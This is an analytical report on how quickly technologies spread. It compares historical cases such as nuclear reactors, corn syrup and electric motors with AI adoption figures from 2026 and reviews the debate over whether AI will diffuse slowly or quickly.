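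Some pairs of cases allow a fairer comparison because one factor is roughly the same in both. France and the United States built much the same reactor, and Europe and the United States had the same process for making corn syrup, so institutions must explain much of the difference in results. Corn ethanol and stalk ethanol earned credits under the same American law, so their results differed mainly because of the technology. Politics seems to explain why a technology did better in some countries than others, while cost explains more of the difference between technologies within a country.

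### Three situations called lag

People call a technology "lagging" in three different situations. It may work but cost more than the incumbent, in which case buyers are right to wait. It may be worth buying but face a ban or some other barrier. Or it may be spreading as fast as old equipment wears out.

Most of the slow technologies cost too much, including farnesene, PHA plastics, microbial artemisinin, NuScale's plant and reactor steam in Texas. Polylactic acid does too, except in uses where customers will pay extra. Nuclear merchant ships were also too expensive, since the Savannah and the Otto Hahn lost money even though foreign ports admitted them. The Abengoa and DuPont ethanol plants fit none of the three descriptions, because their owners never showed that the process worked at commercial scale.

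Clear examples of blocking are rarer, but Germany's last reactors and European corn syrup are two. The reactors had low running costs and operators willing to run them. Corn syrup would have been profitable at the sugar prices that European governments maintained, although neither syrup nor beet sugar could have matched the world price in 1985.

Gas-fired power in Britain is another example, described in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018). A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to drive another. Manufacturers sold the first large ones to Japan and France in 1970, but European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Britain's first commercial plant opened in 1990, and within five years the country had a fifth of the capacity it would eventually build.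 The government had also opened the electricity market to competition, so the end of the restriction does not fully explain the growth. Still, a large and expensive technology can spread quickly once it is profitable and legal.

Nearly all new cars in Norway are already electric, so the spread of electric cars there is now limited mainly by how quickly people replace their old ones. The switch to newer insulin was similar in its later years, when many patients stayed on an older treatment that suited them.

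American reactors are the most disputed case. Devanney and Heninger would say regulation blocked them, while weak demand and poor management suggest they cost too much for other reasons. Both descriptions are partly right for the plants of the 1970s and 1980s. Vogtle is mostly a case of a technology that cost too much. Electric cars in the United States fit all three descriptions, because they cost more than petrol cars, a tariff keeps out cheaper Chinese models, and drivers keep their old cars for years.

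Whether a technology "would have paid" also depends on whether we count costs to society or only to the user. WIPO notes that fossil fuels have an unfair advantage where their users do not pay for the pollution. A background paper for WIPO's 2026 report cites an average estimate of $185 for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide (range $44 to $413). Steam from a reactor costing $10,000 per kilowatt would match the cost of steam from American gas at a carbon price of $140 a tonne with cheap finance and $270 with expensive finance. At the average damage estimate, the Texas project would therefore be worthwhile for society only with cheap finance, and Dow would lose money either way unless there were a charge on carbon emissions.

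### Does unit size explain the pattern?

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) tests whether energy technologies with small, cheap units ("granular") spread faster than those with large, expensive ones ("lumpy"). For a varied sample, it compares the cost of one unit with the number of years the technology took to go from 1 to 50 percent of its market. Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but differences in unit cost accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in time.

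Smaller units also had higher learning rates. The usual learning rate includes savings from building bigger units, so the researchers also calculated a rate per doubling of the number of units that excluded those savings. Smaller units still had higher rates, and unit size explained about a third of the variation on either measure. In a set of 350 power projects, cost overruns tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall with size for wind and solar projects, because a large solar farm consists of many identical small parts.

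These results agree with the contrast between batteries and reactors, but they are less encouraging for builders of small modular reactors than they might seem. The researchers' scale of unit cost runs from about $1 to $100 billion, a range of eleven factors of ten. Shrinking a reactor to a quarter the size of Vogtle's moves it less than one factor of ten along that scale.

Unit size does not explain the microbial products well. A customer can buy a kilogram of bioplastic, but the producer must first build a large factory. The same was true of corn syrup and insulin, which succeeded. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their simple comparison leaves out profitability, which seems to have mattered most in the cases here. They also cite two exceptions, cars, which had small units but spread slowly because they needed roads and changes in how people lived, and nuclear power, which spread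 despite rising costs because governments supported it.

Large units can also have advantages. Wilson and colleagues cite research that attributes almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970 to bigger plants. Small technologies also can't always replace large ones, since no number of electric bicycles can do the work of a long-haul aircraft.

### From invention to wide use

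Gross and colleagues timed 13 successful technologies from the first laboratory test to widespread use. They counted a technology as widespread once the number of products in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, reached 20 percent of its peak. The median time was 32 years. LCD televisions were the quickest, at 20 years, and cars were the slowest, at 69.

Four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for nine consumer and other end-use products. Subtracting the 15 years of gas restrictions from the time for gas-fired plants lowers the electricity median to 39.5 years, which is still 12.5 years longer. Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for new kinds of product. This supports the idea that technologies spread faster when they fit existing habits and equipment, although the groups are so small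 that one unusual case can move a median by several years.

The definition also makes recent products seem to spread faster than they do. If sales are still growing, the latest count serves as the peak, and the date at which the product passed 20 percent of the peak will move later as more people buy it. The researchers included LED bulbs at 24 years even though the bulbs had not reached the threshold by 2016.

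France's reactors took 39 years by this measure, counting from 1941. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* gives less than 20 years for the same reactors, because it counts from the first prototype to 1 percent of the country's electricity. Sovacool's figure for them is 11 years, counting from 1 to 25 percent.

The IEA figures reproduced in WIPO's background paper give the time a technology took to reach a 1 percent share in the first country to do so. This measure makes large technologies look quick. A single 230-megawatt reactor could have produced 1 percent of French electricity in 1973, about 1.8 terawatt-hours, while electric cars need thousands of separate buyers to reach the same share. Solar power took about 30 years from prototype to commercial sale and another 25 to reach 1 percent. Direct reduced iron, which avoids the blast furnace, took about 60 years from prototypes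 to its first commercial-scale plant. The dates in EUCI's *Technologies to bring economies to zero carbon emissions still lacking, IEA says* imply 31 years for wind and 20 for LED bulbs. Reactors therefore rank as faster than solar panels, although panels later became cheap and reactors did not.

### Adoption across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extends the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measures how intensively countries used them.

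Their method starts with a curve of each technology's use over time, adjusted for national income. They estimated the curve's basic shape from countries with long records, mainly the United States, Britain and France. Another country's curve lies farther to the right if it started using the technology later, and lower if it uses the technology less. Growth is fastest soon after a technology arrives and then slows, so they can estimate from the bend in the curve roughly when a country began using it, even if its records start later.

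Technologies reached countries an average of 42 years after their invention, and countries outside the West used them about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. The lag shrank for newer inventions, especially in poorer countries, but the gap in intensity widened by about half a percent for each later year of invention. For inventions a century apart, these trends imply that the lag outside the West fell by about 65 percent and that intensity of use relative to the West fell by about 39 percent. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, adds that the logistic curve no longer fits when researchers measure intensity of use rather than the share of adopters.

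Only 65 percent of the combinations of country and technology gave plausible and precise estimates of the lag. When WIPO extended the work to 31 technologies, it got usable results for 57 percent, and the average lag was 41 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 58 percent of the variation in lags when considered alone, and differences between countries for 28 percent. This agrees with the impression from the cases that a technology's features usually matter more than where people try to use it, at least for the date of first adoption.

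WIPO's average lag of 37 years for electric cars is a poor measure of how quickly they spread between countries. WIPO dates their invention to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although American factories were already making electric cars in 1900. The 37 years also match the gap between that prototype and 2010, the first year in WIPO's data on electric cars.

WIPO also finds that poorer countries are catching up in how intensively they use recent mobile networks. For 4G, it puts them at 135 percent of the level in advanced economies. These figures are based on the number of people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. They therefore show a real gain in coverage, but not necessarily in intensity of use.

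### Sixteen cases, chosen with hindsight

The table has too few cases to settle which cause matters most. It has 16, but six features that could each be favourable or unfavourable allow 64 combinations. About two-thirds of the cases are mainly American, and several share a regulator, a government programme or a company. A mistake about American institutions would therefore affect many cases.

The causes also interact. In the earlier reactor example, a six-year delay cost about three times as much at a 10 percent return as at 6 percent. No calculation can assign that extra cost to regulators or lenders alone, so precise estimates of each one's share of the blame are questionable.

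Hindsight is a more serious problem, because these cases became well known by conspicuously succeeding or failing. The larger samples do not solve it, since Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, and Comin and Mestieri chose major ones that had reached many countries. Their averages measure how long successful technologies took to spread, not how likely a new technology is to succeed, and they may make the usual path from laboratory to market look shorter than it is.

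A better test would choose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out and follow them all. The IEA's guide to clean energy technologies comes closer to this because it tracks many that are still in development. Between 2020 and 2025, only 3 percent of them moved up two steps on its 11-step maturity scale, which runs from first idea to stable mass use.

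## How far AI applications have spread by late 2026

AI chatbots reached more than a billion people within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two figures cannot be added together because many people use both apps, and a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

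### Why business surveys disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI. In the period ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because they come from a narrower question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) notes that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, when the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The figure jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) reports that in October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. That change made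 little difference to the answers.

Other surveys give very different figures. The American figures in the table also come from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) and a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The British figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) and IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).

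| What the survey counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| US firms that paid for AI, from company spending data | September 2026 | More than half |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| UK firms with 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
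| UK firms that handle digital data | 2025–26 | 41% |
| UK firms in a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce | March 2026 | 54% |

Firm size explains part of the variation. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. About 41 percent of these firms used AI in early October, compared with 23 percent of firms with one to four employees. A survey weighted by employment therefore gives a higher figure than one that counts every firm equally.

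Such differences in sampling cannot account for most of the gap between the surveys, though Allen thinks they are probably the main reason for it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting by employment raised the bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent. That closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the bureau's original figure and the executives' 78 percent. The rest must come largely from how the surveys word their questions and who answers them. Someone filling in a government form may not count a few colleagues' use of a chatbot, while an executive may feel pressure to say that the firm uses AI.

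The spending data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. The data leave out free tools, which should make the figure too low, yet it is about twice the Census Bureau's. Ramp's customers probably buy more software than the average firm. The British surveys differ even for large firms, with ONS finding that 49 percent use AI and the government's data survey finding 82 percent. The Census figure is the best guide to the share of American firms using AI, because its sample closely resembles American firms as a whole.

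### Time saved and differences between countries

In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the writer Dror Poleg's summary of survey data. But only 12 percent of workers were using it daily in November 2025, by Allen's figures. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations.

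Workers estimated that generative AI saved them 2.2 percent of their working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That average, which includes people who do not use AI, is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. Scientists use AI more, and it assisted with 10 percent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The figure was 6 percent two quarters earlier and 13 percent one quarter earlier, so the sample is probably small.

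*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Executives could easily miss a saving of 2 percent of working time, and workers may not use that time to produce more. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, and AI models have improved considerably since.

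The differences between countries are much larger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) compared each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to its share of the world's working-age people. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's product, which is not cheap, but the gap resembles the one Comin and Mestieri found in how intensively countries used earlier technologies.

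### Programming: more code changes at one company

Programmers use AI far more than most workers. In a 2026 survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), over 70 percent of developers said they used it daily. The paper follows a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version.

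The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this AI caused, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main model is

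log(pull requests) = D + M + 0.11 × A + 0.025 × log(1 + L)

D is the developer's usual output, and M captures anything that affected everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer is using AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of lines of code AI has written for that developer so far. For someone with about 50,000 such lines, roughly the level these estimates imply for April 2026, the last two terms add up to 0.38, which means 1.46 times as many pull requests.

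The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time. Some of it may be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers, so the total effect could be between 1.46 and 2.09 times. Two other statistical methods put the effect of adopting AI at only 14 to 18 percent, and the higher estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose how much to use AI, and productive ones may have used it more.

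The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase does not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The cost of AI was not much of an obstacle. Spending on the main tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026, which is small compared with a programmer's salary.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

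This company was an unusually favourable place to use AI because it had no spending limits and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Many banks and governments run on much older software.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version published for people to use.

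| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | Agents working alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Excluding agents working alone, commits rose by 145 percent, almost five times the 30 percent increase in releases. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this gap by comparing the same figure for releases with a 180 percent rise in coding activity that includes those agents.

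More code does not lead to proportionally more software because people still have to test it, review it and decide what to publish. The researchers describe each stage as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (a value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all). In a standard form of this model, if one stage produces g times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

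(0.75 × g^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. With unlimited code, g is infinite and the next stage's output rises by only 59 percent. After all five later stages, releases rise by about 9 percent. Agents working with developers did better than that because they also helped with some of the later stages.

Some of the gain from AI is lost even after an app is published. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. App store figures also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which could be where AI helps most.

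The two studies disagree about why the gains increased over time. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers accumulated experience with AI, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. That comparison is weak, though, because the company had few non-users left by then. Demirer and colleagues followed early adopters of one tool and saw their output rise sharply when a better model arrived. If experience matters more, each firm will need time to catch up, whereas a better model can help every user at once.

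### AI prescribing in Utah

A programmer can start using AI without asking a regulator, but normally only a licensed professional may prescribe medicine. Utah can relax some of its rules for AI trials. One trial already lets an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, the state began another, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

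The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI therefore saves doctors little work at first, but the state gets some evidence before it loosens supervision.

That evidence will be limited. If none of the first 500 patients suffered serious harm, that would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 170, at 95 percent confidence. This may be enough for acne cream, but not for a drug with dangerous side effects. Permission is the main limit on AI prescribing, since the software is cheap to run and needs no special equipment. Regulators have a reason to go slowly, because nobody yet has a long record of how often such systems make mistakes with real patients.

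### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis need permission too, as well as cars, depots and chargers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It began admitting riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando later that month. A software recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 Waymo vehicles, which suggests each car gave nearly 20 rides a day. In China, Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai ended that year with more than 1,100 vehicles.

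By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries, though Waymo did the analysis itself. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers together cover that distance in about 20 minutes and cause only one or two deaths in doing so.

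The cars still make some strange mistakes. Waymo issued the December recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Later that month, many of them blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut turned off the traffic lights.

State laws on driverless taxis differ. California requires permits from two state agencies to run a paid service. In New York, the governor proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026. Federal safety standards were also written for cars with human drivers. At the start of 2026, a manufacturer needed an exemption to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals, and the exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo avoids this limit by keeping the steering wheel.

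In New York, the main obstacle is consent. In cities that already allow the service, Waymo's growth depends more on how quickly and cheaply it can add vehicles and depots. Its rides more than tripled in 2025, so the technology is good enough to spread there, although it still has more trouble with snow and unusual events.

### Factory robots

Factories had 4.66 million robots in operation in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and installed 542,000 new ones that year, more than half of them in China. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, which works well when every part arrives in the same position. AI could let robots handle parts that vary. A humanoid robot could in principle use a workstation built for a person, which would make it almost a drop-in product.

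Reliability is the main problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's AI picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. At one part a minute, a robot with that success rate would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to correct each failure. The American company Figure reported a longer trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. But the robots ran for only about 1,250 hours in total, less than one full-time worker would have worked in that time.

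Cost will matter more once the robots are reliable, because a factory can often buy a simpler machine for a repetitive job. Replacing the present stock of factory robots would also take more than eight years at the 2024 rate of installation, even if every new robot used AI.

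## Whether these cases predict the spread of AI

Programmers adopted AI within a few years, but New York still does not allow driverless taxis, and humanoid robots fail too often to work unattended. Researchers disagree about whether programming or the two slower cases are the better guide to the next decade. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while others expect it to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that held back reactors and bioplastics.

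### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, so they do not deny that its effects could be enormous. They divide its progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. In the last stage, organizations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. A laboratory can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the other stages.

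The stages also depend on one another, because developers learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies had to show that each version was safe before putting more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

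Learning can be slow even where nobody is in danger. Much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, and firms may refuse to share sensitive data, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing.

The 2025 essay is already partly out of date. It said AI's effect on professional programming appeared modest, but programmers' output has since risen sharply. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI spreads.

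Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who point to an obstacle and stop there. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Their forecast is therefore partly conditional, since AI would spread sooner if governments took their advice.

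### Electric motors in American factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, provided the historical case behind much of this argument. In 1990 economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little visible effect on productivity. David pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing. The shares in the table come from *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper.

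| Date | Stage of electrification |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Edison and Swan develop practical electric lamps |
| 1881 | First central power stations |
| 1899 | Electric light in 3 percent of American homes, and motors supply less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power |
| About 1920 | Motors supply half of factories' mechanical power |

Motors' share rose from 5 to 50 percent in 21 years. If their final share was close to 100 percent, this implies that they took about 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Corn syrup took about 11 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final share.

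In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. Managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts rather than in the order of the work.

The first factories to adopt electricity kept this arrangement and replaced the steam engine with a large motor, which saved little. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In the 1920s factories increasingly put a motor on every machine, which was called unit drive. Without the shafts, a company could use a lighter, single-storey building, place machines in the order of production, and run only the ones it needed. Workers gained more freedom in how they did their jobs, and firms had to change how they hired and trained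 people.

Few owners wanted to pay for all this while their old factories still worked. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation for the delay, "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Similarly, an old refinery that still works can undersell a new fuel plant.

David and Wright's *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* reports that the amount American factories produced from a given amount of labour and capital rose by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. The total gain was at least 63 percent in those ten years, compared with less than 35 percent in the previous thirty. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

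According to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, David also compared industries to see whether the acceleration in productivity was associated with installing motors. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, and factories changed in many ways during the 1920s. Still, the timing fits David's explanation well, because productivity accelerated when factories reorganized rather than when they first bought motors.

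Only part of this story applies to AI. A company that adopts AI has to reorganize work but does not have to abandon its building, which was the most expensive part of the change for factory owners. At the software company described earlier, AI seemed to help more in new projects than in older ones, much as electric motors helped new factories more than old ones. But a company can rewrite old software far more quickly than it can replace a factory, and AI can help.

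### Why AI might spread quickly

Most AI applications run on computers and phones that people already own, and a customer can try one for a month. AI still requires new data centres, but suppliers finance these before customers commit to anything, whereas nuclear shipping never had a supplier that would equip the ports in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure.

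AI prices can also fall much faster than those of earlier technologies. If the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by two-thirds each year, it would be 92 percent lower after 2.3 years, while batteries took about 15 years to become that much cheaper. Customers may not see all of that saving, because newer models often do more computing for each task.

Second Thoughts adds that cautious firms may have little choice but to adopt AI, because start-ups or companies in lightly regulated countries could adopt it first and take their customers. Competition should push firms to adopt AI in software or advertising, where new firms can enter easily. It puts less pressure on a hospital or a public authority, which can keep its users even if it changes slowly.

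The most ambitious argument is that AI can do the reorganizing itself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that slow diffusion is an excuse for the abilities AI lacks. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join the economy without waiting decades for it to adapt to them. An AI with human abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy any AI worker that did the job well. By this reasoning, AI had not spread further in late 2025 because it could not yet learn on the job as people do.

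This seriously challenges the comparison with electricity, because electric motors could not redesign factories. But the immigrant example also shows that ability gets people into jobs quickly only where employers are free to hire them, and the argument is weakest where they are not. Even an excellent, experienced surgeon who moves to another country often waits years for a licence.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI's abilities. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the subject's most famous, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because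 it consists largely of trying many ideas and measuring which ones work. The evaluation group METR has found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks doubled in a year, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that it cannot replace a video editor even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem. Patel expects AI researchers to fix this by making as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

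Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that AI ability will explode before 2029, producing AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. But even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is 14 years away. Electric motors took more than twice that long to go from 10 to 90 percent of factory power.

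Other critics accept some delay but think it matters little. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI, and that smartphones and social media are better comparisons than personal computers. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* argues that diffusion adds some years but doesn't change the eventual outcome. That may be true, but those years still matter for a forecast of how fast AI will spread.

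The best reply from those who expect AI to spread slowly is that large changes require more than intelligence. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes this point about the Industrial Revolution, which involved changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. An AI might plan such changes in an afternoon, but people would still have to agree to them and crews would have to do the building.

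Adoption figures are unlikely to settle the dispute soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that small economic gains today could mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that firms are still making investments that will pay off later.

### A ten-year project with faster design

Simple arithmetic shows how much the remaining steps matter. If AI speeds up some steps of a project and the steps follow one another, then

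new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the total time that those steps used to take, and k is how many times faster they become. Suppose that design and paperwork take 2 years of a 10-year project, and AI does them ten times faster. Then s is 0.2, k is 10, and the project takes 8.2 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 8 years.

The table divides the other 8 years into 2 for approval and 6 for construction.

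| What changes | Design and paperwork, years | Approval, years | Construction, years | Total, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Approval time also halves | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Construction time halves instead | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Both halve | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Halving construction time without AI would save 3 years, while designing ten times faster would save 1.8 years. AI would therefore help large projects most by making builders more productive, such as by scheduling crews better or controlling robots. Regulators could also shorten approval by using AI to check documents, but it would help less where they are waiting for test results or for patients to finish a trial.

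The steps also affect each other. At Darlington, crews had trouble because the reactor's design was unfinished. If AI finished the drawings in time and this saved a year of delay on site, the 8.2 years would become 7.2.

AI can also create work for other people. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who notes that an opponent of a building project can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer. If such objections added a year to the approval stage, the project would take 9.2 years, and more than half of the time saved on design would be lost.

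By the same formula, a ten-month programming job takes 1.9 months if AI can do 90 percent of it ten times faster. The tenfold speedup saves 81 percent of the time on this job, compared with 18 percent on the construction project.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that when productivity grows unevenly, the slowest sector can hold back the rest. The Gradient illustrates this with an economy that produces only essays and buildings, where writing essays 100 times faster might only double total output.

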